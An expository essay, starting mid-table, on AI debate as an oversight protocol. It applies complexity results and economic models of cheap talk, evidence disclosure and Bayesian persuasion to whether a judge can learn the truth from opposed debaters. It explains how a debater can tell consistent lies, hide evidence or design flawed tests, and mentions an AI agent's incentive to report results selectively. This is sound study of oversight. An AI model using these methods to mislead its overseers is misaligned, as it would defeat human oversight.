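| Fixed memory, no time limit, no coin tosses | Only what the judge could decide alone | Problems solvable in time 2 to the power of a multiple of the input length | Problems solvable with memory proportional to the input length, if the program may guess |
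| Fixed memory, no time limit, a fixed number of coin tosses | P | EXP | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic memory, polynomial time, any number of coin tosses | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Hiding messages helps most when the judge has little memory. Suppose Alice writes out a long computation as a series of snapshots, each too long for the judge to remember. To show that one snapshot does not follow from the one before, Bob marks a spot in each, so the judge has to remember only a few symbols around the marks. But Bob has to start marking before Alice reaches the mistake. If she could see his marks, she would write that step correctly and make his accusation look false.

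This method also depends on prediction. Demirci and colleagues assume each debater always sends the same message in the same situation, so for every lying Alice there is some Bob whose marks fall in the right places. They point out that there may be no such Bob if Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to make her next mistake.

People who judge AI debates are often short of time. The first row shows no gain from letting Bob hide messages when time is the judge's only limit. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz) shows that coin tosses don't change this much. The judge in a refereed game has no more time, but can question both sides in private.

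A judge with little memory gains a lot from keeping its coin tosses secret from the debaters. With private coins, logarithmic memory and polynomial time, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, even when the debaters hide nothing from each other. Demirci and Say cite an earlier result that a judge with logarithmic memory can decide only problems in NP if both debaters see the coin tosses.

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, September 2026) proves that the judge with fixed memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can be made more reliable in debates with complete information. Alice takes the judge through a computation that reads the question in several places at once. The judge can keep track of only one place, so it secretly picks one at random and checks what Alice reports about it. In the earlier version of this protocol,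 a lie about another place could keep the judge computing forever, and repeating the check did not help.

Gezer solves this by letting Bob concede a round as soon as he sees a false report. If the judge has missed the lie, the round ends and the judge starts another with a new secret choice. An honest Alice always wins. If the computation reads the question in four places, Gezer's formulas give 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses for a 99% chance of rejecting a false claim, however long the question is.

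The method does not carry over directly to debates in which Bob hides his moves. His moves affect which places the computation reads, so only he can report what those places contain, and Alice cannot tell when he is lying. Gezer calls this an "information barrier".

### Hidden messages and hidden facts

In all these theorems, the judge can consult the whole question, and the only private information is what somebody has said, planned or drawn at random during the debate. None of the theorems covers a question that depends on a fact the judge does not have, such as whether a pump seal is sound.

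Barnes and colleagues excluded questions that debaters could answer only by having seen what happens, not by understanding the problem. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, caused trouble because videos showed how the toys behave but nobody could find a convincing explanation. They did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but cannot say why it is right.

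Cross-examination can still expose a careless lie about a hidden fact. If Alice claims to have inspected the pump seal but hasn't decided how to describe it, separate copies of her may give different descriptions. But if she knows the seal is cracked and decides in advance to say it is black, smooth and undamaged, every copy will give that same description.

In the seating problem, every possible plan puts two feuding cousins together, so Bob can always find a flaw in a false claim. But a false description of a seal can be consistent, because many sound seals are black, smooth and undamaged. Bob may know that this seal is cracked, and as a copy of Alice he can predict all her answers, but no question he could ask will make her copies contradict each other.

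## Why claims that nothing can check leave the judge no wiser

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. If a friend phones to say she is waiting under the station clock, you believe her because she wants you to find her. A debater describing a hidden pump seal has no such reason to help the judge. Its goal is a particular verdict, so the judge can learn from its description only to the extent that this goal gives it a reason to be truthful.

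### One adviser who knows the answer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose an engineer has inspected a pump and knows how worn it is. The wear, t, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A manager decides what fraction y of the repair budget to spend. The manager wants y to equal t and loses (y − t)². The engineer likes new equipment, so he wants y to equal t + b and loses (y − t − b)², where b is his *bias*.

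Let b be 0.1. If the manager believed exact figures, the engineer would add 0.1 to each one. The manager would expect this and subtract 0.1, the engineer would then add 0.2, and so on. But a vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the engineer says "light wear" when t is below 0.3 and "heavy wear" when it is above. The manager spends the average for the range, which is 0.15 for light wear and 0.65 for heavy. When t is exactly 0.3, the engineer would like the manager to spend 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either report suits the engineer equally well. Below 0.3 the engineer prefers to say "light", and above 0.3 "heavy". Neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

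Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this form under standard assumptions. The sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. In the pump example, each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer intervals:

| Engineer's bias | Most intervals possible | Manager's typical error (root mean square) |
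|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

If there is only one interval, the engineer says the same thing about every pump, and the manager does no better than without advice. Economists call this *babbling*. It is an equilibrium however biased the engineer is, because if the manager ignores the engineer, the engineer has no reason to say anything meaningful.

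A debater assigned to argue that a seal is sound has even less in common with the judge than the engineer does. The engineer at least wants to spend more on a worn pump than on a new one, but the debater wants the same verdict whether or not the seal is sound. If some sentence made the judge more likely to answer "sound", the debater would use it in either case, so the judge cannot learn anything about the seal from the words of one such debater alone.

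### Adding an opponent

It is natural to hope that a second debater, with the opposite aim, will put this right. But when nobody can check the debaters' claims, four assumptions are enough to rule that out:

- **Only the transcript counts.** The judge's verdict, and so each debater's reward, depends on what the debaters say and on nothing else.
- **Anyone can say anything.** Every statement is available in every state, at no cost.
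- **The game is zero-sum.** One debater's gain is the other's loss.
- **Somebody knows.** At least one debater knows the state.

In a very small example debate, A and B can each speak either briefly or at length, and the combination of their choices sways the judge. For each combination, the table gives the chance that the judge answers "sound", which A wants to raise and B wants to lower.

| | B speaks briefly | B speaks at length |
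|---|---|---|
| **A speaks briefly** | 80% | 50% |
| **A speaks at length** | 60% | 70% |

If A speaks briefly a quarter of the time, at random, the chance of a "sound" verdict is 65% whatever B does. The chance is the same whatever A does if B chooses by tossing a fair coin. Neither debater needs to know anything about the seal to play this way.

A real debate needs a much larger table, with a row for every plan that A could follow from the first statement to the last and a column for each of B's plans. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to every finite zero-sum game. It states that there is always a number like the 65% here, which one player can secure and beyond which the other need not let it go. The rest of the argument takes four steps:

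1. The table is the same whether the seal is sound or not, because the debaters can say the same things in both states and the judge reacts only to what they say. Let q be the chance of a "sound" verdict that the theorem gives for this table.
2. A has a safe way to play that secures at least q against anything B says. B has a safe way to play that keeps the chance at or below q. Both work in either state.
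3. Suppose both debaters know the state. In equilibrium A never accepts less than q in either state, and B never allows more. The chance of a "sound" verdict is exactly q for sound seals and exactly q for unsound ones.
4. Suppose only A knows the state. A still gets at least q in each state, since it could otherwise switch to its safe play. B cannot tell the states apart, but its safe play keeps the average over both at or below q. If two numbers are each at least q and their average is at most q, both equal q. The same reasoning works with the roles reversed if only B knows.

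The last step can fail when neither debater knows the state alone, because the debaters then hold different pieces of the answer.

The prior for "sound" is 0.7, so the judge is right in 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) of cases, or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is never more than 0.7, and it reaches 0.7 only when q is 1, meaning the judge always answers "sound". The judge in the small example, with q at 0.65, is right in 0.56 of cases and would be right more often by skipping the debate and always answering "sound".

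The argument does not depend on how the judge reaches a verdict, so it applies to a shrewd judge, a gullible one, or one who announces a rule in advance and sticks to it. Adding rounds makes the table larger, but it is still identical in both states.

The debate's effect on the judge's beliefs depends on how the developers score it. Suppose A's score is the judge's posterior for "sound", and B's is the negative of that. The four steps show that A scores the same whether the seal is sound or unsound. But if the posterior moves at all, a judge who reasons correctly from the evidence will give "sound" a higher average posterior when the seal is sound than when it is unsound. For example, if the posterior is 0.9 after half of the debates and 0.5 after the other half, it averages about 0.76 for sound seals and 0.57 for unsound ones. In general, the gap between the two averages is the variance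 of the posterior divided by 0.7 × 0.3. Because A scores the same in both states, the gap is zero, so the posterior never leaves 0.7.

If only the verdict counts, the judge's posterior can move a little. A might use one phrase slightly more often for sound seals than for unsound ones, so that the posterior rises to 0.78 when the judge hears the phrase and falls to 0.61 when he or she doesn't. The verdict is "sound" either way, so A has no reason to avoid the hint. But a hint that changed the verdict would take a win away from one of the debaters, so the judge gets no more seals right.

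### A check, hard evidence or a cost of lying

The judge can gain when any one of the assumptions behind this result fails. Suppose the judge can inspect one seal in ten, chosen at random, before giving a verdict. Even if the debaters' statements are still uninformative, the judge is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 of cases. Hard evidence helps in a different way, by making some moves possible in only one state. In the original pump example, B could show a maintenance log only if a technician had found a leak, which is how the judge reached 0.88.

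Lying may also have a cost. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory about direct communication assumes either hard evidence or free lying. In between, a lie is possible but expensive, for instance because the liar risks a fine or has to forge accounts. A small cost may achieve little. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003), a single sender has two channels, one free and one on which misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

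*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) is closer to debate. It studies two opposed senders who both know the state perfectly and incur larger penalties for bigger lies. In some equilibria, the decision maker does as well as if fully informed, but these depend on the decision maker holding odd beliefs. A minimal requirement that beliefs be sensible leaves an essentially unique equilibrium, in which the senders reveal only part of what they know. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) likewise finds that fully revealing equilibria exist but "are not plausible".

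In AI debate, someone has to give the debaters a reason not to lie. A developer can penalise lies in training only by detecting some of them, which requires some way to check their claims. If other training had made a system reluctant to lie, the judge could learn something from the debate, but only because the system was already somewhat honest.

### Advisers who partly agree

Most of the hopeful results about consulting two experts come from dropping the zero-sum assumption. Suppose the manager asks two engineers how worn the pump is, and both would like to spend 0.1 more than the manager would. They write down their figures separately, and the manager follows the lower one. If one engineer tells the truth, the other cannot raise the spending by exaggerating. The other can only lower it by giving a smaller figure, which neither engineer wants. So both tell the truth, and the manager learns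 the wear, t, exactly. One engineer alone would reveal only whether the wear was light or heavy. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit this observation to Krishna and Morgan.

The engineers can defeat the rule if they talk to each other first. If both add 0.1 and the manager believes the lower figure, both get exactly what they want.

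*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) mainly studies two experts who speak in turn, with the second hearing what the first said. In that setting, no equilibrium reveals everything the experts know. If both experts lean the same way, the second adds nothing useful. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a further round of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. This is weaker support for AI debate than it seems, because the experts are not playing a zero-sum game. One may want to spend a little more than the decision maker and the other a little less, but both would be unhappy with a decision far from what the facts justify.

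The manager can use such a shared dislike even without a rebuttal. Suppose one engineer wants to spend 0.1 more than the manager, the other wants to spend 0.1 less, and both report a figure at the same time. If the figures match, the manager spends that amount. If the engineer who wants to spend more gives the higher figure, the manager spends either nothing or the whole budget, choosing whichever leaves a liar no better off than the truth would have, no matter which engineer lied. If the engineer who wants to spend less gives the higher figure, the manager spends an amount halfway between the two figures. Under these rules, neither engineer gains by lying.

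*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) gives the general condition for this kind of equilibrium. For every pair of conflicting reports, the receiver needs a response that would not reward either sender for having lied. For the two engineers, the condition holds as long as each bias is at most 0.25. Above that, the manager has no such response to some pairs of reports, so full revelation is impossible. As the biases grow, each engineer cares less about accuracy and more about pushing the spending up or down, and the game comes closer to a zero-sum debate.

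The fully revealing equilibrium is implausible even when biases are small. Suppose both engineers report honestly, but the one who wants to spend more reads a dial as 0.51 and the other reads it as 0.50. Spending any amount between 0.31 and 0.70 would reward one of them for lying if the other's figure were the true one, so the manager must spend far less or far more than either report suggests. Lu (2017) requires equilibria to hold under a broad range of beliefs about errors in what the senders observe. Under that requirement, full revelation is impossible however large the range of possible states, and the senders reveal only which interval the state lies in, as Crawford and Sobel's single sender does. The receiver still benefits from consulting two senders with small and opposite biases.

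### Questions with more than one dimension

If a decision has several parts, two experts can disagree strongly and still reveal everything they know. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that this is possible in almost all such cases, however large the conflict of interest. The method is to let each expert influence the decision only in a direction where that expert has no bias.

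Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who must divide a budget among education, the military and healthcare. Two analysts know the best division, but the left-wing analyst wants too much for education and the right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. The policymaker sets education spending by the right-wing analyst's report and military spending by the left-wing analyst's report, and gives the rest to healthcare. The left-wing analyst can therefore affect only the split between the military and healthcare, and has no reason to misreport it. Likewise, the right-wing analyst can affect only the split between education and healthcare, and has no reason to misreport that.

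Because spending cannot be negative, the two analysts' reports can conflict. Suppose the best division is 40% for education, 30% for the military and 30% for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 80%, the two reports add up to 110% of the budget. The policymaker knows that something is wrong but not who is lying, and has to respond in a way that benefits neither analyst. Battaglini's proof avoids the problem by assuming that any policy is possible, so no two reports can conflict.

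The policymaker in this example can respond suitably by giving everything to healthcare, which neither analyst wants. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the set of possible policies is bounded and the biases are large, full revelation requires an outcome like this that is bad for both experts. If the set has a smooth edge, such an outcome exists only if both experts are biased in exactly the same direction.

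Meyer and colleagues add that the receiver may not know which way the experts lean. To get full revelation, the receiver must then respond to conflicting reports in a way that would deter lying whatever the experts' biases are. They also answer the objection about small mistakes by showing that, in their setting, whenever full revelation is possible, it is possible with small penalties for small discrepancies. In the budget example, the policymaker could ask both analysts for both figures, fund education and the military at the lower figure for each, and give the rest to healthcare. An error of one percentage point would then move only one percent of the budget.

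In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a simple version of Battaglini's game with people in a laboratory. The state had two parts, each with two possible values. Receivers could learn more from two senders than from one. How much they learned depended on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on one of the parts, and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

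The method needs a response that is bad for both analysts, and without healthcare in the budget there isn't one. If the budget covers only education and the military, every pound that one analyst loses goes to the other's favourite cause. A debate in which one side wins and the other loses has the same problem. This is true even if a question about a pump also involves valves and bearings, because a debater rewarded only for winning cares about each part only as far as it affects the verdict. Developers could make the game less strictly zero-sum by changing how they reward debaters, but two debaters who can both gain from the same outcome may also both gain from the same lie.

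### Do lies give themselves away?

A common reply is that liars can't claim whatever they like, because a lie has to fit everything else the liar says, and a good opponent will keep asking questions until the liar contradicts themselves.

One thought experiment tests this with a judge living in 1800. A time traveller has to convince the judge that she played the video game Fortnite before her journey, and an opponent who knows the modern world equally well denies it. The example began as an objection to debate, since the traveller would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet to someone who could hardly verify any of it. The reply, which largely persuaded the objector, was that the judge can decide without understanding all this. The traveller only has to make her account more plausible than the opponent's, which she can do by pointing out holes in what the opponent says.

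The judge can test part of the dispute. If the opponent says electricity doesn't exist, the traveller can invite the judge to touch a Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge that had been giving people shocks since the 1740s. The shock would make the rest of her story more credible. But a better opponent would accept that electricity, computers and Fortnite all exist, and say that the traveller spent the day reading a book. Neither story would then have a flaw that the other debater could point out.

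The same goes for the pump seal. The lying debater can accurately describe a different seal, and that description will contain no contradictions.

Consistency helps the judge when a story implies something the judge can test. If B says the seal has been leaking oil for a week, the floor under the pump should be oily, and the judge can go and look. But a debater that knows what the judge can see will choose its story to fit, for example by saying that the leak drains into a closed pipe.

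Checking for consistency also helps when the liar has a poor memory or cannot work out a consistent story. In *Communication with forgetful liars* (Jehiel, 2021), a person who has lied does not remember what the lie was. When asked the same thing again, the liar has to guess from the kinds of lies told across all the possible states, and may give a different answer. Someone who told the truth can repeat it. Jehiel identifies when repeated questioning almost always brings out the full truth, and uses the model to explain why criminal investigators question people in elaborate ways. An AI debater can usually reread the transcript, so it has little to forget. Cross-examination hides part of the transcript from the debater, but the debater can still use a story it settled on beforehand.

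*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, by Glazer and Rubinstein, assumes that a liar has a good memory but limited reasoning. A listener announces the conditions that a speaker's profile must meet, and a speaker whose true profile fails them can present a false one if they manage to think of one that passes. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) shows how the listener can exploit the liar's limited reasoning. With a sufficiently complex questionnaire, the listener can respond correctly to everyone who answers truthfully while giving liars almost no chance of success, because liars have to work out which combinations of answers the listener will accept instead of just reporting the facts.

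A judge could try this with the pump by asking for its temperature, pressure and flow at twenty different moments. The laws of physics connect these numbers, so a debater that made them up carelessly would get caught, but one that could simulate a working pump would give numbers that all fit together. This is a serious limitation for AI debate, which is meant for systems that can work out more than their judges can. Training makes the check even less effective, because a debater that loses when its answers are inconsistent has a reason to prepare more consistent ones next time.

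## What debaters reveal when evidence can be withheld but not forged

A debater may be able to invent consistent readings for a pump, but it cannot forge a signed inspection report, though it can hide a real one. How much the judge learns from such hard evidence depends on how the judge interprets a debater's silence and whether the opponent has the same evidence.

### The unravelling argument

Suppose an inspector has graded a pump seal from 1 (about to fail) to 5 (as new), with each grade equally likely. The judge knows that Debater A has the signed report, and A wants the judge's estimate of the grade to be as high as possible.

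If A never showed the report, the judge would estimate 3, the average. When the grade is 5, A does better by showing the report. Once A shows every 5, silence means the grade is 4 or lower, and the judge's estimate after silence drops to 2.5. A now does better by showing 3s and 4s as well. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, so the estimate drops to 1.5 and A starts showing 2s. Only the 1s are left, and A gains nothing by hiding them because the judge now takes silence to mean a 1.

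Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and credited essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman. In Milgrom's model, a seller has several pieces of data about a product, can conceal any of them but not misreport them, and earns more the more the buyer buys. The seller could always disclose everything, so whatever the seller does instead must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full facts would. If it were ever higher, the buyer would overestimate quality on average, which a buyer who reasons correctly doesn't do. The buyer's estimate therefore always matches the full facts. In equilibrium the buyer shows what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be.

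This works only if the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which people can rarely prove. In *Hotelling Lectures*, Lipman (2023) gives the example that someone with $20 can prove they have at least $10 by showing it, but can never prove they don't have more hidden.

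For unravelling to occur, the debater must also gain from every improvement in the judge's opinion, which is a problem when the judge gives a simple verdict. Suppose A's report says either "sound" or "not sound", and the judge's prior for "sound" is 0.7. If the judge answers "sound" only when shown proof, A shows every favourable report and the judge is always right. But Lipman shows that games of this kind have a second equilibrium, in which A never shows anything and the judge always answers "sound", so the judge is right only 70% of the time. A has no reason to show a favourable report, because it wins without doing so. If the developer instead scored A by the judge's posterior for "sound", A would gain by showing a favourable report, and the unravelling would start again.

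### Opponents who have the same evidence

Unravelling works only if the judge knows what evidence A has, knows what A wants, and draws the right conclusion when A says nothing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between the parties could make up for a judge who doesn't meet these conditions. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition, and that competition generally isn't enough to help one who is neither. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and less strategic sophistication.

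*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition from earlier work. If in every state some party wants that state known, and the parties can prove what they know, full revelation is the only equilibrium. A debate over whether a pump seal is sound meets this condition if both debaters have the inspection report, because A wants the judge to know when the seal is sound and B wants the judge to know when it is unsound.

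The judge can then be quite naive, believing whatever a document proves and inferring nothing from a debater's silence. If the grade is 2 and A keeps quiet, this judge would still estimate 3, so B shows the report. If the grade is 4, A shows it. Whenever the judge would otherwise be wrong, the mistake hurts one of the debaters, and that debater can correct it.

Competition doesn't bring out the evidence when the rivals benefit from the same mistake. Suppose two firms are bidding to refurbish the pump, and both have a report showing that the seal is as good as new. Neither wants the manager to see it, because the manager would then cancel the work. A naive manager pays for the refurbishment. A manager who knew that the firms had a report would be suspicious when neither showed it, but would have been just as suspicious if a single firm had stayed silent. Milgrom and Roberts also found settings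 in which the decision maker needs both competition and scepticism.

Each debater must be free to release what it has without the other's permission. Lipman describes a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two colleagues share a record of their work and each wants to look good. If either can release the record alone, the usual unravelling leads to full disclosure. If both must agree, some records stay hidden, and outsiders blame neither colleague because they can't see who refused. Requiring joint consent would be worse in a zero-sum debate, because any document that helps one debater hurts the other, who would refuse to release it.

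Disclosure may also take time or effort, such as finding a document and explaining it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that in this case, under some conditions, a sender discloses less when others disclose more. An extra sender can leave the receiver worse off.

### Proving only that one answer is wrong

Full revelation is possible without a document that settles the question. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) look for rules that lead a decision maker who knows very little about the speakers' aims or strategies to the truth. When the speakers have conflicting preferences, very limited evidence is enough, because someone will always want to correct a mistaken conclusion.

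Lipman's lectures illustrate this with two lawyers who disagree about damages. Lawyer 1 wants a large award and lawyer 2 a small one. Both know the true figure, but only lawyer 2 has evidence, and it is weak. She can pick a single figure and prove that the damages are not equal to it, provided that this is true. The case goes as follows:

1. Lawyer 1 names a figure.
2. Lawyer 2 presents her one piece of evidence and names a figure of her own.
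3. If lawyer 2 has disproved lawyer 1's figure, the judge awards lawyer 2's figure. Otherwise the judge awards lawyer 1's.

Suppose the true damages are £40,000. If lawyer 1 claims £60,000, lawyer 2 proves that the damages are not £60,000 and says they are zero, and the judge awards nothing. If lawyer 1 claims £40,000, lawyer 2 can't disprove it. Lawyer 1 therefore tells the truth, and the judge gets the right answer without having to know what range of figures is plausible. The order matters because lawyer 2 wouldn't know which figure to disprove if both lawyers had to speak at once.

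Cheap talk (claims the judge cannot verify) between two opposed debaters does not help the judge, but the judge can learn everything if one debater can disprove a single false statement. In an earlier paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi (1992) reached a similar conclusion for parties whose payoffs depend on the decision and not directly on what they know. A debater rewarded only for winning is one such party.

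The lawyers' rule is accurate, though, only if lawyer 1 knows the exact answer and lawyer 2 can disprove every wrong answer. If lawyer 1 honestly misjudges the damages and claims £41,000, lawyer 2 disproves that figure, and the judge then believes lawyer 2's claim that the damages are zero.

### When a debater may have nothing to show

A judge often doesn't know whether a silent debater is hiding something. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studies an arbitrator who decides how much a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify the documents the two sides submit, but not how much each side knows. Shin concludes that the unravelling argument then has "no force", because a silent party may have nothing to submit.

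Debaters who can withhold evidence still disclose some of it. Lipman traces the standard model with one sender to Dye's 1985 work on accounting. Suppose the condition of a seal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and A has a report of it with probability q. A shows the report only if it beats the estimate the judge would make if A stayed silent. That estimate averages over the cases in which A has no report and the cases in which A is hiding a bad one. It is 0.41 when q is 0.5 and 0.24 when q is 0.9. As q rises, the estimate falls and A shows more of the bad reports, but A shows all of them only when q reaches 1.

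Some evidence suggests that people read silence this way. Lipman describes a 2003 study in which Shin applied the model to share prices. If managers announce successes as soon as they can prove them and never announce failures, a period without news should lower the price. A success announced late should raise the price more than one announced early. Shin found that the data fitted this account better than one in which firms have to disclose everything.

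With two debaters, the judge has to compare how often each would have had evidence to show. Suppose A has a certificate for 90% of sound seals, B has a log for 50% of unsound ones, and each shows whatever helps it. If neither shows anything, the seal is either sound without a certificate, which happens in 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 of cases, or unsound without a log, which happens in 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The posterior for "sound" is 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32, so the judge should answer "not sound" even though the prior for "sound" was 0.7. If the two percentages are swapped, the posterior is 0.92.

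When both sides are silent, their silence thus counts against the side more likely to have had proof, so that side in effect bears the burden of proof. In Shin's analysis, the arbitrator likewise uses a simple decision rule that depends on how well informed each side is likely to be.

### The log that A hides

In this version of the maintenance log example, the only change is that technicians write a log for every unsound seal. They still write none for sound ones. A has the log whenever one exists and always hides it. B has a copy with probability r and shows it.

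The judge learns nothing from A's silence, because A would have no log to show even if the seal were sound. B's silence is evidence that the seal is sound. Sound seals make up 0.7 of all cases, and unsound seals for which B has no copy make up 0.3(1 − r), so the posterior for "sound" after B's silence is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3(1 − r)).

| Chance that B has a copy (r) | Posterior for "sound" after silence | Share of seals the judge gets right |
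|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In the top row, debater A always knows the answer, yet the judge does no better than the prior. The overlap in the debaters' access to evidence protects the judge.

For the judge to see a piece of evidence, only the debater it helps needs a copy. A log can only help B, so B's copy is the one that matters. But developers seldom know in advance which side a document will favour. Suppose there are ten documents, each equally likely to help either side. If the developer gives each one to a single debater at random, on average five will go to the debater they hurt and stay hidden. If both debaters get all ten, the judge will see every document that matters.

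When the evidence is lopsided, a second debater on the same side may help the judge more than an opponent would. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee that, when senders may or may not be informed, the receiver can sometimes do best with two senders who have the same extreme preference. This could happen with the log. If two debaters both argue that the seal is unsound, and each independently has a copy half the time, at least one has it for 75% of unsound seals. The judge is then right in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85% when A replaces one of them.

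The judge also has to know roughly what r is. In every row of the table, the verdict after silence is "sound", so a mistake about r only makes the judge too confident or not confident enough. With a prior of 0.4 for "sound", a mistake about r can also make the verdict wrong, because silence should change the answer to "sound" only if r is above one third. A judge who believes that B nearly always has a copy, when B never does, will answer "sound" every time and be right in 40% of cases. Always answering "not sound" would be right in 60%.

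### Choosing which test to run

Being able to hide bad results also affects what people do before there are any results. In an example Lipman describes from his work with Ben-Porath and Dekel, a manager who cares only about this year's share price chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble that is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. Investors can't see the choice. If they expect the safe project, the price after silence is 4. The manager can then secretly take the gamble, prove a 6 if it succeeds and there is proof, and otherwise say nothing and still get a price of 4. This makes the gamble tempting even though it is worth only 3 on average. Investors foresee this, so they don't pay 4 after silence, and the manager ends up worse off than if hiding results had been impossible. In the general model, the loss can approach half the value of the best project. An AI agent that developers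 reward for the results it chooses to report would have a similar incentive to gamble.

Requiring debaters to report every result removes that temptation, but they may still be able to choose which test to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) study a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out and must by law report its full outcome. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and initially thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth.

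The prosecutor can do better with a deliberately flawed test. It returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. The result is "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to maximise convictions. Following the result is still rational because it is reported truthfully.

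A graph of the chance of conviction against the judge's probability of guilt shows why the figure is 60%. The chance of conviction is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. A test splits the prior of 0.3 into posteriors that must average 0.3. The prosecutor's best result is therefore the greatest height, at 0.3, of any straight line joining two points on the graph. That line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

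Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their method is close to Aumann and Maschler's analysis of repeated games, in which two players play the same zero-sum game forever and only one of them knows which game it is. Whenever the informed player uses this knowledge, the opponent can learn something from the move. Only the long-run average payoff counts, so the early moves don't directly affect it and matter only as signals. Deciding how much to reveal through them is mathematically the same problem as designing the prosecutor's test.

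The pump seal example has the same numbers as the prosecutor example, because the prior for "not sound" is 0.3, and B takes the prosecutor's place. If B can choose any test, it picks one that flags every unsound seal and 3/7 of the sound ones, and the judge answers "not sound" 60% of the time. The judge is right about all the unsound seals and 4/7 of the sound ones, or 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 of cases, the same as with no test.

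One question on AISI's list for economists is whether a receiver who knows that an AI system is trying to deceive it can get more information by limiting the form of the system's messages. In this example, limiting the tests can help. If the judge refuses any test that flags more than 10% of sound seals, B's best choice is one that flags exactly 10%, and the judge is then right in 93% of cases (0.3 + 0.63). But to enforce the limit, the judge has to know how often the test gives false alarms.

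### When both sides can run tests

If A can also run any test it likes, B's flawed test no longer works. Suppose the tests so far leave the judge with a probability of 0.8 for "sound". If the debate ended there, the judge would answer "sound" and B would lose. A decisive test would give B a one in five chance of winning, so B runs it. A has the same reason to run it if the judge is leaning towards "not sound", so the testing continues until the judge is no longer in doubt.

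| Who can run tests on the seal | What happens | Verdicts of "sound" | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The judge relies on the prior | 100% | 70% |
| Only A | A is already winning and runs no test | 100% | 70% |
| Only B | B runs the prosecutor's test | 40% | 70% |
| Both | Somebody runs a decisive test | 70% | 100% |

The judge always reaches the right answer after hearing both debaters, but hearing only one does not improve the judge's accuracy. This result depends on both debaters having access to the decisive test.

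Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general theorem about senders who choose tests at the same time, at no cost, and with public results. They call a set of available tests *Blackwell-connected* if each sender alone can bring about any more informative outcome that the group could produce together, whatever the others do. If this holds, rivals never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever they want the public to believe. If it fails, collusion would reveal more for some preferences. When all senders also have the same tests, adding a sender or making their aims more opposed cannot reduce the information in the least informative equilibria.

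In their example of the condition failing, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each drug works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work well. Testing a drug can win over the second group but puts off many in the first. If neither company tests, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%. If both do, each sells to 34%. Whatever the rival does, a company sells more by not testing, so patients learn nothing. Colluding companies would run both tests. If each company could also test its rival's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium again.

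A cap on how much each side can investigate has a similar effect. In another of their examples, two food companies can each commission research on the safety of genetically modified ingredients, but only the company that uses these ingredients gains from public confidence in them. If that company can pay for as much research as it wants, the public learns the answer. If each company can produce only a limited amount, the company that doesn't use them contributes nothing, and the public learns less than it would if both contributed.

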